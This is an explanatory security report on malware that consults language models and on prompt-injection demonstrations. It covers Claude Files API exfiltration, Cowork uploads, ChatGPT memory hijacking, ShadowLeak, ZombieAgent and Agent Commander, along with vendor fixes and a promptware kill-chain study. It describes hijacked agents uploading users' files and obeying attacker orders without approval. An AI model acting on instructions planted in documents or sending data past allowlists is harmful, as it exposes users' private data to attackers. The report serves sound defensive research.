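Talos studied CLOSEDQUORUM through static analysis, reading its code without running it, and could establish how the voting works. But the developer's public build had placeholders instead of API keys, so it could not have consulted any model. Its webhook, an address to which a program can post messages, was also a dummy. Talos therefore never saw the whole system run.

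Development builds show that the developer could insert real keys when producing a copy, so working copies may exist. Fetterman has no confirmation that anyone deployed one. Talos linked the developer to criminal forum posts, dating back to 2025, about carding (the trade in stolen payment cards). These posts make it less likely that the malware was a harmless research project, but they do not show that it had any victims.

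The evidence for NIK C2 is better. Talos found at least three versions of the implant in circulation, and the additions from one version to the next suggested an experienced team. It also found an active server whose security certificate contained a name that matches text in the implant. Talos therefore judged with moderate confidence that NIK C2 is a working framework rather than a proof of concept.

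An active server shows that somebody had set up the framework, but not how many machines the operators controlled or whether they ever used the command that queries OpenAI. The evidence for SesameOp was stronger in this respect, because Microsoft's team found that implant inside a victim's network.

### Other malware that consults models

Talos found CLOSEDQUORUM with CAIRN, a research toolkit that it released on the same day. (Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) concerns a different Cairn, an open-source framework for AI agents that attackers used in break-ins.)

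CAIRN relies on the fact that malware which queries a model usually has to contain some readable traces of doing so, such as instructions for the model, a provider's address or an API key. Fetterman (2026), in *Introducing CAIRN*, calls these traces "cognitive artifacts". The toolkit searches for them in metadata about suspicious files, such as text extracted from a file or a record of how it behaved in a sandbox. Analysts therefore do not need to download or run the malware. CAIRN has up to 24 filters for finding candidates, and it sorts the results into three tiers:

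1. the file contains AI-related traces;
2. the combination of traces suggests that the program really uses AI;
3. the file matches a confirmed, named malware family.

The first tier is weak evidence, because a legitimate program that calls OpenAI also contains OpenAI's address. Talos also defines AI-integrated malware broadly, including programs that attack AI systems or steal access to them, so a count of CAIRN's results would not measure how much malware takes decisions from a model. Even a good match does not prove that the malware works. Proving that it does takes "rather more investigation", according to the show notes for *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing*, a Beers with Talos podcast episode about CAIRN.

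According to Markovic, the earliest known example is LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported in real attacks in July 2025. Mandiant calls it PROMPTSTEAL. LAMEHUG prompts a Qwen model on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to write commands for exploring the infected machine and stealing data. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) explains that such malware appeals to attackers because it can adapt to the machine it infects instead of carrying only code prepared in advance. Akamai, a network and security company, also describes LAMEHUG as a real malicious use.

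PROMPTFLUX uses Gemini to rewrite its own code, which makes the malware harder for antivirus software to recognize. Google called it experimental in November 2025, but Mandiant has since reported that attackers deployed it.

Most of the evidence about x47.c, the botnet that uses Grok to choose among predefined actions, comes from its seller. *Windows Botnet x47.c Offers AI API Draining, 18 Attack Methods* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Qrator worked from an advertisement, technical documentation, screenshots and messages. The seller asked between $200 and $950, and only the top package included the AI feature. If Grok does not respond, the malware uses built-in rules instead.

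*Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) describes VOLTA, an infostealer that first collects passwords, payment cards and access to online accounts. It can then send a model a profile of the victim, including details such as home address and employer, and ask it to rank what the attacker could make money from. Check Point had predicted in February 2026 that attackers would gain most from this kind of sorting. The AI step is optional, and VOLTA steals the same data without it.

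| Malware | What the model does | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | Writes commands for exploring the machine and stealing data | Ukraine's response team reported real attacks |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's code | Mandiant reports that attackers deployed it |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Chooses the next action | No confirmed deployment |
| x47.c | Chooses actions that keep the malware on the machine | A seller's advertisement and documents |
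| NIK C2 | Answers the operator's prompts | Talos saw an active server |
| VOLTA | Ranks the victim's assets after the theft | A sample that Talos calls mature |

### Whether a model that chooses actions is a channel

Talos describes CLOSEDQUORUM's design as "LLM-as-C2", with the AI providers taking the place of the attacker's server. The comparison is reasonable because the implant contacts an outside service, acts on the response, and can't make progress if the service stops responding.

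But the attacker is not at the other end of this link. After writing the menu and the question, the attacker cannot use the models to add an action, change the target or call off the attack. A choice from four options also carries at most two bits of information, while an operator of SesameOp could leave any order that the implant was able to run.

MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, keeps ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks involving AI. The ATLAS entry for C2 through AI services, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, describes the adversary's commands as traveling inside the service's normal traffic. CLOSEDQUORUM does not fit that definition, because the models choose the commands in the operator's place and no message from the operator passes through them.

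The dummy webhook suggests a separate connection for sending out the stolen data, probably through the chat service Discord, which Talos mentions in its advice on detection. If so, CLOSEDQUORUM would have an ordinary covert channel for exfiltration, alongside the AI services it uses to choose its actions.

NIK C2's operator controls the implant through the attackers' own servers, and the implant relays messages between the operator and an AI service. In Check Point's test, an AI assistant was itself the link between the operator and the implant. If OpenAI refused every request, NIK C2's operator would lose the AI's analysis but could still control the machine. Defenders can block the attackers' servers as they would with older malware.

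The prompts can still carry stolen data out of the victim's network. If the operator has a model analyze recorded keystrokes, the implant sends them to OpenAI. That counts as exfiltration, even though the attacker receives a copy by another route.

Other malware separates orders from decisions even more clearly. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) analyzes a botnet whose tools the company found in an unprotected online archive in August 2026. CARBONATO installs an unmodified open-source AI agent on infected machines and gives it malicious instructions. Its operators then use the messaging service Telegram as the channel for sending the agent tasks, and the model determines how to carry them out.

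Akamai describes other malware that only imitates requests to a model's API. These fake requests can hide an attacker's messages without involving any model.

The distinction matters when a provider closes the account that the malware uses. If the account carries a real C2 channel, the attacker loses contact with the machine. With CLOSEDQUORUM, the attacker has no contact to lose, but the implant loses its source of instructions. Closing the account would achieve much less against x47.c, which falls back on its own rules.

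### What attackers lose by depending on someone else's model

VOLTA's developer evidently expected some models to refuse to help, because the malware turns to others if the first one refuses. In August 2026, however, Cisco Talos examined logs of attackers' conversations with AI tools and found that the models' safeguards gave little protection against most of the attackers it studied.

Those attackers could rephrase a request that a model had refused, but malware that runs unattended usually sends the wording its developer gave it. A provider could therefore disable every copy at once by training its next model to refuse that request. Providers could also disable the malware by accident when they retire old models, which they do regularly. A copy that requests a retired model by name will get an error, much as SesameOp would after OpenAI shut down the Assistants API.

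Decipher quotes further weaknesses listed by Talos, including request limits and answers in the wrong format. The tie-breaking rule also makes CLOSEDQUORUM somewhat predictable. Adding more providers protects the malware if one has an outage or refuses a request, but it also makes the malware easier to notice. Many legitimate programs contact one of these AI services, but far fewer contact several and also read stored passwords or tamper with other programs. Talos recommends that defenders look for this combination.

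API keys are another weak point. If a key is inside the malware, anyone who obtains a copy can find it and report it to the provider. Fishbein and a colleague searched for AI keys in files on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for scanning. They found 647 different keys, and about 99.5% no longer worked. Most came from ordinary Android apps, and many of the files were old, so the figure does not measure how fast providers shut down attackers' keys. Fishbein suspects that providers scan VirusTotal for their own keys and revoke them automatically. If so, a key inside malware may stop working soon after the first victim uploads a copy.

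The account behind a key can also lead investigators to the attacker. Paying for the account leaves a financial record, though Fishbein describes middlemen who accept cryptocurrency without checking customers' identities. Attackers also use free accounts, stolen keys and privately run AI servers that their owners have left open to the internet. By using open servers, attackers avoid the big providers' rules and records but lose the main benefit of a trusted service.

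The provider can also read much more of this traffic than of SesameOp's encrypted messages, because CLOSEDQUORUM's menu and VOLTA's profile of the victim have to reach the model in readable form. The malware therefore sends the provider a description of the attack, and the same wording may appear in requests from many victims. Whether anyone notices depends on what the provider keeps and checks.

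### When the key belongs to the victim

NIK C2 can avoid some of these problems by using the victim's OpenAI key. If the operator does not supply an API key, the implant looks for one on the infected machine. Talos considers this deliberate. It works only if the victim has stored a key there, which is most likely on machines used to develop or run software with AI features.

As Mascellino reports, OpenAI would then bill the victim, and its access logs would show the victim's key. Talos concludes that nothing in those records would point to the attacker. The requests also come from the victim's own machine, so an investigator at OpenAI would see an established customer using its own account from its usual network address.

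If an attacker uses one account for many victims, the provider could see a single key in use at several unrelated companies, trace the payment and warn the companies. If the attacker uses each victim's own key instead, each infected machine appears to be a separate customer, and nothing in the billing records connects them. The prompts might still connect them if the operator asked similar questions each time. The victim has evidence that OpenAI lacks, because the implant remains on the machine and keeps contacting the attackers' servers.

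Blocking also becomes harder, because a company that has its own OpenAI key probably needs to reach OpenAI and so can't block the address. Some organizations use tenant restrictions, which let users reach a cloud service only through the organization's own account. These restrictions can stop an implant that brings an attacker's key, but not one that uses a stolen company key, because that key belongs to the permitted account. OpenAI could suspend the account, but this would also cut off an innocent customer.

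The victim can at least revoke the key without waiting for OpenAI, though its own programs will then stop working until they receive a new one. The implant takes whatever key it finds, so if the company puts a new key on a machine that is still infected, the attacker can use that one as well.

Unexpected charges may be the first sign of stolen AI access. An operator who asks a few questions about stolen data will add little to the bill, but other attackers run up large costs. Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, describes three cases with losses of $25,000, $600,000 and nearly $1 million. The seller of x47.c advertises the cost to the victim as a feature. One command sends repeated paid requests with a victim's key until the credit runs out, and the seller suggested using it against business competitors. Mascellino notes that the requests go straight to the AI provider,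 so filters on the victim's website cannot stop them. The documentation does not show whether the botnet can steal the keys it needs.

Qrator advises companies to revoke exposed keys, compare their AI bills with their normal usage, and set spending limits, including on automatic top-ups. A spending limit caps the loss even if nobody notices the theft, but the company's own AI features stop working once the attacker has used up the credit. According to Okta, some providers log affected users out and remove their payment cards when they detect this kind of abuse.

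## Claude's Files API and data sent to an address on the allowlist

Between October 2025 and March 2026, researchers published three demonstrations of an attack that hijacks Anthropic's Claude through indirect prompt injection. Claude then uses the attacker's API key to upload the user's private data to the attacker's Anthropic account. Unlike NIK C2, the attack needs no implant on the victim's machine. NIK C2's operators can also use the victim's API key, while this attack relies on the attacker's. None of the researchers reported a real victim.

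### How the data gets past the allowlist

Claude can write code and run it in a sandbox. In 2025 Anthropic gave this sandbox limited internet access so that Claude could download software components. An allowlist restricted the sandbox to a few domains, including that of Anthropic's own API.

All of Anthropic's API customers use that address, and anyone can open an account and get a key. One of the API's functions, the Files API, stores files that customers upload for Claude to work with.

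Suppose an invoice from an attacker contains instructions for the accounts department's agent to upload the payroll folder to Anthropic's API with the attacker's own key. If the agent obeys, the network filter lets the files out because the API's address is on the allowlist. The attacker then retrieves them from an ordinary Anthropic account.

### Rehberger's report and Anthropic's first answer

The security researcher Johann Rehberger found this weakness in October 2025. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes the demonstration. When a user asked Claude to summarize a malicious document, Claude used a memory feature Anthropic had just added to look up the user's most recent chat, then uploaded a copy to Rehberger's account. Claude refused some of his other attempts, so an attacker could not always count on success.

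The Files API accepted files of up to 30 megabytes, and an attacker could have Claude send several. This method is therefore much better suited to stealing large amounts of data than Check Point's web-fetch relay.

The attack worked only if the sandbox had network access. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reported at the time that access was on by default "on certain plans", without naming them. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* lists it as on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans, which individuals use, and off for Enterprise. It lists the Team plan as on in one place and off in another. If the defaults were the same in October 2025, individual users were the most exposed, because they have no IT department to review the setting.

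The setting's default was labelled "Package managers only", meaning services that supply ready-made software components. But the first entry on its allowlist was Anthropic's API, which is not a package manager. Rehberger warned that users might assume the default was secure.

Rehberger reported the problem on October 25 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it considered the problem a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed because the default network settings let the data out. "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries," he wrote. On October 30, after he had published his findings, Anthropic told him that such reports were in scope and that it had closed his by mistake.

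A company that classifies the issue as a model safety problem will train the model to refuse more malicious instructions, while one that classifies it as a security vulnerability will also change what the sandbox can send. Rehberger proposed changing the sandbox so that Claude could communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic later adopted nearly the same idea for another product.

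### The same weakness in Claude Cowork

In January 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work that reads and edits files in a folder on the user's computer. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. The VM can contact only a limited set of domains, and Anthropic's API was again one of them.

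Two days after the release, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which demonstrated Rehberger's attack on the new product. In the test, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential real estate documents and a file that appeared to explain how to analyze them but contained a prompt injection. Without asking the user for approval, Cowork uploaded a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers to an account that stood in for the attacker's. The attacker could then have Claude answer questions about the stolen document.

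PromptArmor ran this test on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, it also got Cowork to upload customer records using Opus 4.5, a larger model that is better at resisting prompt injection. PromptArmor does not give a success rate for either model.

Anthropic had warned Cowork's users to avoid granting access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor pointed out that the company was also encouraging people to use Cowork to organize their desktops. It agreed with the software developer Simon Willison that it was unfair to expect people who don't program to recognize a prompt injection. Anthropic has since made much the same argument in *How we contain Claude across products*, which says that an office worker without technical training shouldn't have to judge the commands an agent runs. Anthropic also found that Claude Code users approved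 about 93% of the permission requests they saw.

According to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, Anthropic confirmed in January that it planned to change Cowork's VM and how it interacted with the API.

The original route through Claude's website also stayed open for some time. In March 2026, *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) described a third demonstration, in which the security company Oasis Security got an ordinary claude.ai session to search the user's past conversations for sensitive material and upload it through the Files API. Anthropic fixed the flaw that had let the researchers hide their instructions from the user. According to the article, last updated on May 27, Anthropic was still addressing the remaining issues.

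### How the repair checks the account

Anthropic had published its account of the Cowork repair by the end of May 2026. It does not say when it made the change or describe any outside test of it. The repair works in four steps:

1. Each session in the VM receives its own token, a temporary credential with limited permissions. The user's main credentials stay outside the VM.
2. When code in the VM sends a request to Anthropic's API, a proxy inside the VM intercepts it. A proxy is a program that receives traffic and decides whether to pass it on.
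3. The proxy looks at the credential in the request. If it is the session's own token, the request goes through. The proxy rejects any other credential, including a valid key from a paying customer.
4. The proxy also blocks settings in a request that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere on the internet.

The last step addresses a problem like the one Check Point demonstrated. If Anthropic's servers fetched a page for the VM, the VM's allowlist would not limit where that request went.

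The table compares the old and new rules.

| Request from the VM | Domain check only | Domain and account check |
|---|---|---|
| To Anthropic's API with the session's token | Allowed | Allowed |
| To Anthropic's API with an attacker's key | Allowed | Rejected |
| To another approved domain | Allowed | Allowed |
| To a domain not on the list | Rejected | Rejected |

The account check works because it distinguishes between two requests that a domain check would treat the same. An attacker can put any instructions and any key in a document, but the proxy only lets a request through to Anthropic's API if it carries the session's token, which doesn't give access to the attacker's account. OpenAI had to identify the SesameOp account before it could disable it, whereas Cowork's proxy needs no list of bad accounts because each session has only one legitimate credential.

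The proxy rejects the attacker's key even when the attacker has deceived the model. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who sends the same document to thousands of people could expect to deceive the model in some cases.

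Anthropic put the proxy in the VM because its own servers can't distinguish a request made with the attacker's key from a customer's routine file upload to their own account. Only the VM has the information to show that the request came from somebody else's session.

### What the repair leaves open

Other approved domains are the most obvious gap. Anthropic describes an account check only for its own API, and Rehberger had warned in October that other domains on the default list might allow similar leaks. The list for Claude's web sandbox includes GitHub, where anyone can open an account. Whether an attacker could leak data through a particular site depends on which of the site's functions the sandbox can reach.

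Connectors, which link Claude to services such as a mailbox or a document store, are a second route. Anthropic warns on its help page that they can still communicate when an administrator has turned off the sandbox's network access. In Cowork, connectors on the user's computer now run outside the VM, so the VM's proxy does not control them. Anthropic says other proxies enforce network and file policies on tool calls, but a hijacked agent that has the user's permission to send email could still send it to the wrong person.

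It is also unclear which products have the repair. Anthropic describes it for Cowork's VM but does not say whether claude.ai, where Rehberger first found the weakness, has an equivalent. The claude.ai sandbox runs on Anthropic's own servers, so the company could presumably put a similar check around it. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* says Cowork sessions can now run in Anthropic's cloud as well as on the user's computer, but the published description of the proxy does not mention cloud sessions.

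Finally, the repair assumes that the user's computer is free of malware. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) covers a demonstration by the security company Armadin, in which an attacker who could already run programs on a Windows computer removed Cowork's network limits. Anthropic does not consider this a security issue, because the attacker must already have broken into the computer. That is reasonable for the files, since such an attacker could probably steal many of them without Cowork. But the VM might help the attacker avoid notice. Anthropic acknowledges that security software on the computer can't see inside the VM, and that administrators can only retrieve logs afterwards.

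### What a domain on an allowlist permits

Anthropic's earlier article *Beyond permission prompts* said that restricting Claude to approved servers would prevent a hijacked Claude from leaking sensitive information. After the Files API case, Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant". Whoever approves a domain also approves every function the sandbox can reach there, including functions they don't know about.

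Large providers often put unrelated functions under one domain. An organization might allow docs.google.com so that its agent can read shared documents, but PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist* points out that the same domain hosts Google Forms, which collects data for whoever created the form. In January 2026 Willison described this problem in Superhuman's AI email assistant, which allowed images from docs.google.com. Researchers found that an attacker could use the permission to send data to a form. Superhuman treated the problem as urgent and fixed it.

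The risk grows when an allowlist rule covers more addresses than the developer needs. A developer who needs one storage folder at Amazon or Microsoft may approve every address under the provider's domain. Any other customer, including an attacker, can then create a folder that the rule covers.

A site's main function can be enough to make it unsafe to allow. PromptArmor tested Antigravity, Google's programming agent, in November 2025 and found that its default browser allowlist included a site where anyone can create a web address and see the requests sent to it. In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a hijacked agent used that site to send out a user's passwords and code. PromptArmor did not report the problem to Google before publishing because Google already warned new users about the risk of data exfiltration.

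### Sandboxes from other companies

There appears to be no public report of another AI company's sandbox leaking files through the company's own model API, though this may partly reflect how little companies publish. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, praised Anthropic's account because companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust those sandboxes.

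The closest parallel is AgentCore Code Interpreter, a sandbox for customers' agents from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS documents that the sandbox's "Sandbox" network setting restricts outside access but lets code reach S3, Amazon's storage service. In Sonrai Security's *Global S3*, the researcher Nigel Sood showed that code in the sandbox could read and write storage belonging to unrelated AWS customers, and he used this to build a working C2 channel. Like the Claude attacks, this was a demonstration that relied on an approved service where the attacker can also be a customer.

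AWS has left this access in place, and Sood does not call it a vulnerability. He argues that Amazon cannot know which storage each customer's code needs, so new limits could break legitimate programs. Anthropic had an easier task because a Cowork session needs only one credential for Anthropic's API. AWS customers can solve the problem themselves by running the sandbox in a private network and listing the storage it may use. AWS also offers an automated compliance check that marks the "Sandbox" setting as non-compliant, according to AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*.

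OpenAI limits the exposure of Codex, its programming agent, mainly by keeping it offline. Its *Agent approvals & security* explains that the cloud version can download software during setup but has no internet access while the agent works, unless the customer turns that access on. OpenAI also removes the customer's stored secrets before the agent starts.

Customers who turn on internet access can choose a preset list of domains for downloading software. In *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, published on Embrace The Red in 2025, Rehberger showed that an attacker could communicate with a hijacked agent through domains on this list. PromptArmor warns in *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* that attacks researchers demonstrated against the list still work.

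OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a further option, which is to permit only requests that normally read data. That would block an ordinary file upload, but it gives less protection against small leaks, because a request to read a page can itself contain data, as the Antigravity demonstration showed.

ChatGPT's sandbox used a stricter arrangement in early 2026. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found that code there had no general internet access but could install software components through OpenAI's internal proxies, without contacting public sites directly.

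Microsoft's Copilot Cowork failed differently. Its sandbox was supposed to block network access, but PromptArmor bypassed the block and demonstrated two-way C2 with an outside server. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* reports that Microsoft had mitigated the flaw by August 19, 2026, eight weeks after learning of it. Because the traffic broke the sandbox's rule, Microsoft could fix the enforcement without reconsidering which destinations to permit.

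Another solution is to separate the agent from the code it runs, since the agent has to contact a model but code that builds a spreadsheet, for example, usually does not. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for companies that run their own agents, lets the agent reach the model provider by domain name but normally gives the code sandbox no outside access. If a task needs the internet, the request triggers an approval process and the traffic goes through a proxy that inspects it. Code in such a sandbox could not upload files to a stranger's account. The agent's own connection is still allowed by domain name, so a company would need a separate check on which account the agent uses.

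## ChatGPT and personal agents under an attacker's remote instructions

Between January 2025 and March 2026, researchers published four demonstrations of attacks on ChatGPT and personal agents. In at least two of them, the attacker could keep sending new orders to a hijacked agent, so the connection served for command and control (C2) as well as theft. In the Files API demonstrations, the attacker had to decide in advance what to steal and could not send further orders.

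### How a hijacked agent differs from an infected machine

An attacker who hijacks an agent does not need to install malware, because the agent already has its user's access and follows instructions in the text it reads. If the agent can save that text, the attacker's instructions can persist.

Suppose the accounts department's agent reads a malicious invoice and saves the invoice's instructions in its memory. It may follow them again the next day, even if nobody reopens the invoice. If the instructions tell it to check a web page, the attacker can change its orders by editing the page. The agent sends the results back with tools it already has permission to use, such as a browser or an email account.

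This arrangement also has drawbacks for the attacker. An implant runs an order exactly as its developer programmed it to, while a model interprets the order and may refuse or carry out only part of it. The attacker is also limited to what the agent can do, so an agent that can read invoices but not payroll files is of little use for stealing payroll data.

### Remote control through ChatGPT's memory

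Johann Rehberger, who later found the weakness in Claude's sandbox, reported the first of the four attacks to OpenAI in October 2024. He presented it at the security conference Black Hat Europe and published it in January 2025. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes how he used two normal features of ChatGPT, its ability to open web pages and its memory, which saves information about a user and adds it to later conversations.

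In the demonstration, a user had ChatGPT open a page that Rehberger had prepared. ChatGPT saved his instructions in its memory, and in later conversations it fetched new ones from GitHub. Rehberger used these to plant false memories, including one that the user was 102 years old, and then had ChatGPT generate a picture based on them. GitHub served the same purpose as Google Sheets did for GRIDTIDE, but there was no malware on the victim's machine.

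Getting data out was harder because OpenAI had introduced a check in December 2023 that limited which addresses ChatGPT would open during a conversation. Rehberger found more than one address that passed this check and let him read whatever was sent there. As in the Files API case, the attacker could also use an approved domain.

Rehberger recommended that OpenAI ask users before saving a memory, tighten the address check, and stop ChatGPT from using tools automatically once a chat contained untrusted content. OpenAI strengthened the address check around August 2025, about ten months after his report, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. This stopped the leaks he had shown. The check had gaps until then, and Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists another leak of chat history and memories that Rehberger published on August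 1.

The stronger check limits what ChatGPT can send out but does not stop an attacker from planting instructions. Researchers at the security company Tenable also planted memories in ChatGPT and stole existing ones, and SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI patched only some of the flaws they found.

### ShadowLeak, a theft by email

*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, concerns Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour gathering information and then writes a report. Users can connect it to services such as Gmail. Radware set up a mailbox containing one email with an employee's name and address and another with malicious instructions. When the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's messages, it read both emails and sent the employee's details to a server that stood in for the attacker's.

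The user did not have to open the malicious email or click on anything. But the attacker could not change the instructions after sending the email, so ShadowLeak demonstrated exfiltration but not C2.

Radware's early attempts failed because the agent recognized the requests as malicious. The researchers kept revising the email until it worked every time in repeated tests, though they do not say how many they ran. The model's training therefore stopped the cruder versions but not an attacker who could keep trying.

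Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and acknowledged it on September 3. Radware expected the same attack to work through other connected services, such as document stores and calendars, but demonstrated it only with Gmail.

### Why the stolen data never crosses the victim's network

Some earlier attacks on AI assistants leaked data through the user's browser. The assistant's answer included an image stored on the attacker's server, and the browser's request for that image contained the stolen data. Because the request came from the user's computer, the company's firewall could log or block it.

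Deep Research opens web pages from OpenAI's servers instead. In ShadowLeak, the data took this path:

1. The emails went from Google's servers to OpenAI's, because the user had connected the mailbox to ChatGPT.
2. The agent read them on OpenAI's servers and picked out the employee's details.
3. OpenAI's servers sent the details to the attacker's server.

The employee's computer only sent a question to ChatGPT and received a report, so the company's firewall and web proxy would record an ordinary ChatGPT session, and security software on the computer would find nothing wrong. Even Check Point's relay left more evidence, because it needed a malicious program on the victim's machine to start each exchange.

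Blocking the attacker's address at the company's firewall would not help either, because the traffic does not pass through it. Radware says it found no restriction on which addresses Deep Research could open directly, although OpenAI did restrict the images that ChatGPT displayed.

Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits from the conclusion that older tools cannot detect these leaks. The conclusion is still sound, because it follows from where the browser runs. The theft can still leave records elsewhere, since OpenAI can log the addresses its servers open and an email provider can log which messages a connected service reads. But the email provider's log would show only that the messages were read by a service the user had approved.

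### ZombieAgent and OpenAI's check on links

Radware reported a second set of attacks to OpenAI in September 2025 and published them on January 8, 2026, under the name ZombieAgent. They got around the protection that OpenAI had added after ShadowLeak. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* describes four scenarios:

- a malicious email made ChatGPT leak data from the user's mailbox;
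- a malicious file that the user shared with ChatGPT had a similar effect;
- ChatGPT leaked addresses from recent emails, so that the attacker could send the same malicious message to more people;
- a malicious file planted lasting rules in ChatGPT's memory.

Whenever the user sent a message, the planted rules made ChatGPT read an email from the attacker and follow its instructions. They also made it save sensitive information that the user mentioned. An attacker could presumably change the instructions by sending another email, which would make the victim's mailbox a C2 channel.

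Radware (2026) warned of a "worm-like" campaign that could spread through an organization from a single email. In SecurityWeek's account, however, the attacker sends the malicious message to the new victims, so the spread is less automatic than "worm-like" suggests. The press release also quotes a Radware executive saying that attackers "are already exploiting" the lack of visibility into agents. That statement, which Radware classes as forward-looking rather than historical fact in the release's legal notice, is not evidence of a real ZombieAgent attack.

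OpenAI released a fix on December 16, 2025. According to Briefly's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a summary of an Ars Technica report, ChatGPT stopped opening links from emails unless they appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied them.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can itself contain stolen data. ChatGPT therefore opens an address automatically only if it is in an index of those already found by OpenAI's crawler, a program that explores the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address in the index is unlikely to contain anyone's secrets. For any other address, ChatGPT either looks for a different site or warns the user first.

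OpenAI decided against using a list of trusted sites, partly because such sites often forward visitors elsewhere. It also worried that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. Rehberger called the new check a significant improvement but noted on his blog, Embrace The Red, that small amounts of data could still leak. Every team at OpenAI also has to build the check into its own product.

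Other companies' assistants need their own protection. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes another demonstration, in which a researcher at the security company Adversa got Grok to leak users' chats and other personal information. Grok was still leaking data in August 2026, about two months after its owner learned of the problem.

### Agent Commander and personal agents

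In March 2026, Rehberger demonstrated a C2 server built for hijacked agents. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* shows it controlling OpenClaw, NanoClaw and Kimi Claw, three personal agents that can keep working while their users are away. Rehberger hijacked them through an email, a website and a document. The agents then regularly contacted his server for new tasks.

Rehberger wrote the tasks in ordinary English. In one test he told OpenClaw to open an Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it to his server. He could also ask an agent to examine its host machine and summarize what it found. An operator of NIK C2 must choose from programmed commands, but an operator of Agent Commander can state a goal and leave the agent to work out the steps. Rehberger expects this to reduce the skill attackers need.

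The agents did not always follow the planted instructions. One noticed them while summarizing its notes for the day, another stopped following them after a while, and some carried out only part of them. Rehberger gives no success rates, so it is hard to say how useful such a channel would be to a real attacker, who might not know whether an agent had finished a task or dropped it.

The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 caught more of the attacks, though Rehberger eventually found reliable ways to bypass it. NanoClaw used a much older model by default, and he found it very easy to hijack in that configuration.

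Rehberger does not name a vendor fix for Agent Commander. OpenClaw's developers had patched hundreds of vulnerabilities within weeks, but his method relies mainly on agents following instructions in what they read, so no single patch would stop it. He has not released the tool widely.

| Demonstration | Product | Could the attacker send new orders? | Vendor's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control through memory, published January 2025 | ChatGPT | Yes | Around August 2025, for the data leaks |
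| ShadowLeak, 2025 | ChatGPT's Deep Research | No | Early August 2025 |
| ZombieAgent, January 2026 | ChatGPT with connected services | Probably, by email | December 16, 2025 |
| Agent Commander, March 2026 | OpenClaw, NanoClaw, Kimi Claw | Yes | None named |

A company is more likely to notice Agent Commander than ShadowLeak if the agent runs on an employee's computer, because the agent then contacts the attacker's server from inside the company's network. A firewall there can log or block the connection.

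### How many attacks reach command and control

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that attacks of this kind have become a form of malware. They call it promptware: text, images or audio that make an AI application carry out malicious actions. Their paper divides an attack into seven stages:

1. *Initial access*: the attacker's instructions reach the model.
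2. *Privilege escalation*: the instructions overcome the model's training to refuse.
3. *Reconnaissance*: the hijacked application finds out which data and tools are available.
4. *Persistence*: the instructions survive beyond a single exchange, for instance in memory.
5. *Command and control*: the application collects new orders from the attacker.
6. *Lateral movement*: the attack spreads to other agents, users or programs.
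7. *Actions on objective*: the attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data.

An attack can skip stages. ShadowLeak, for example, stole data without persistence or C2.

The researchers examined 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Only two reached C2 through prompts alone. One was Rehberger's control of ChatGPT through its memory. The other was Reprompt, a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot in which the assistant repeatedly fetched new instructions from the attacker's server during a session. Agent Commander appeared too late to be included. The researchers included ZombieAgent but did not classify it as reaching C2, although its planted rules come close to meeting their definition.

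In several other cases, researchers got an agent to run code that installed a conventional implant, which then handled C2 instead of the agent. That helps explain why C2 through prompts is rare. An attacker who can already run code has little reason to depend on a model that may ignore instructions, and one who can steal the files in a single step may not need C2 at all.

Attacks have nevertheless become more elaborate. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No case covered more than five stages. The counts in the paper's table add up to 22 cases that reached four stages, although its abstract gives the total as at least 21.

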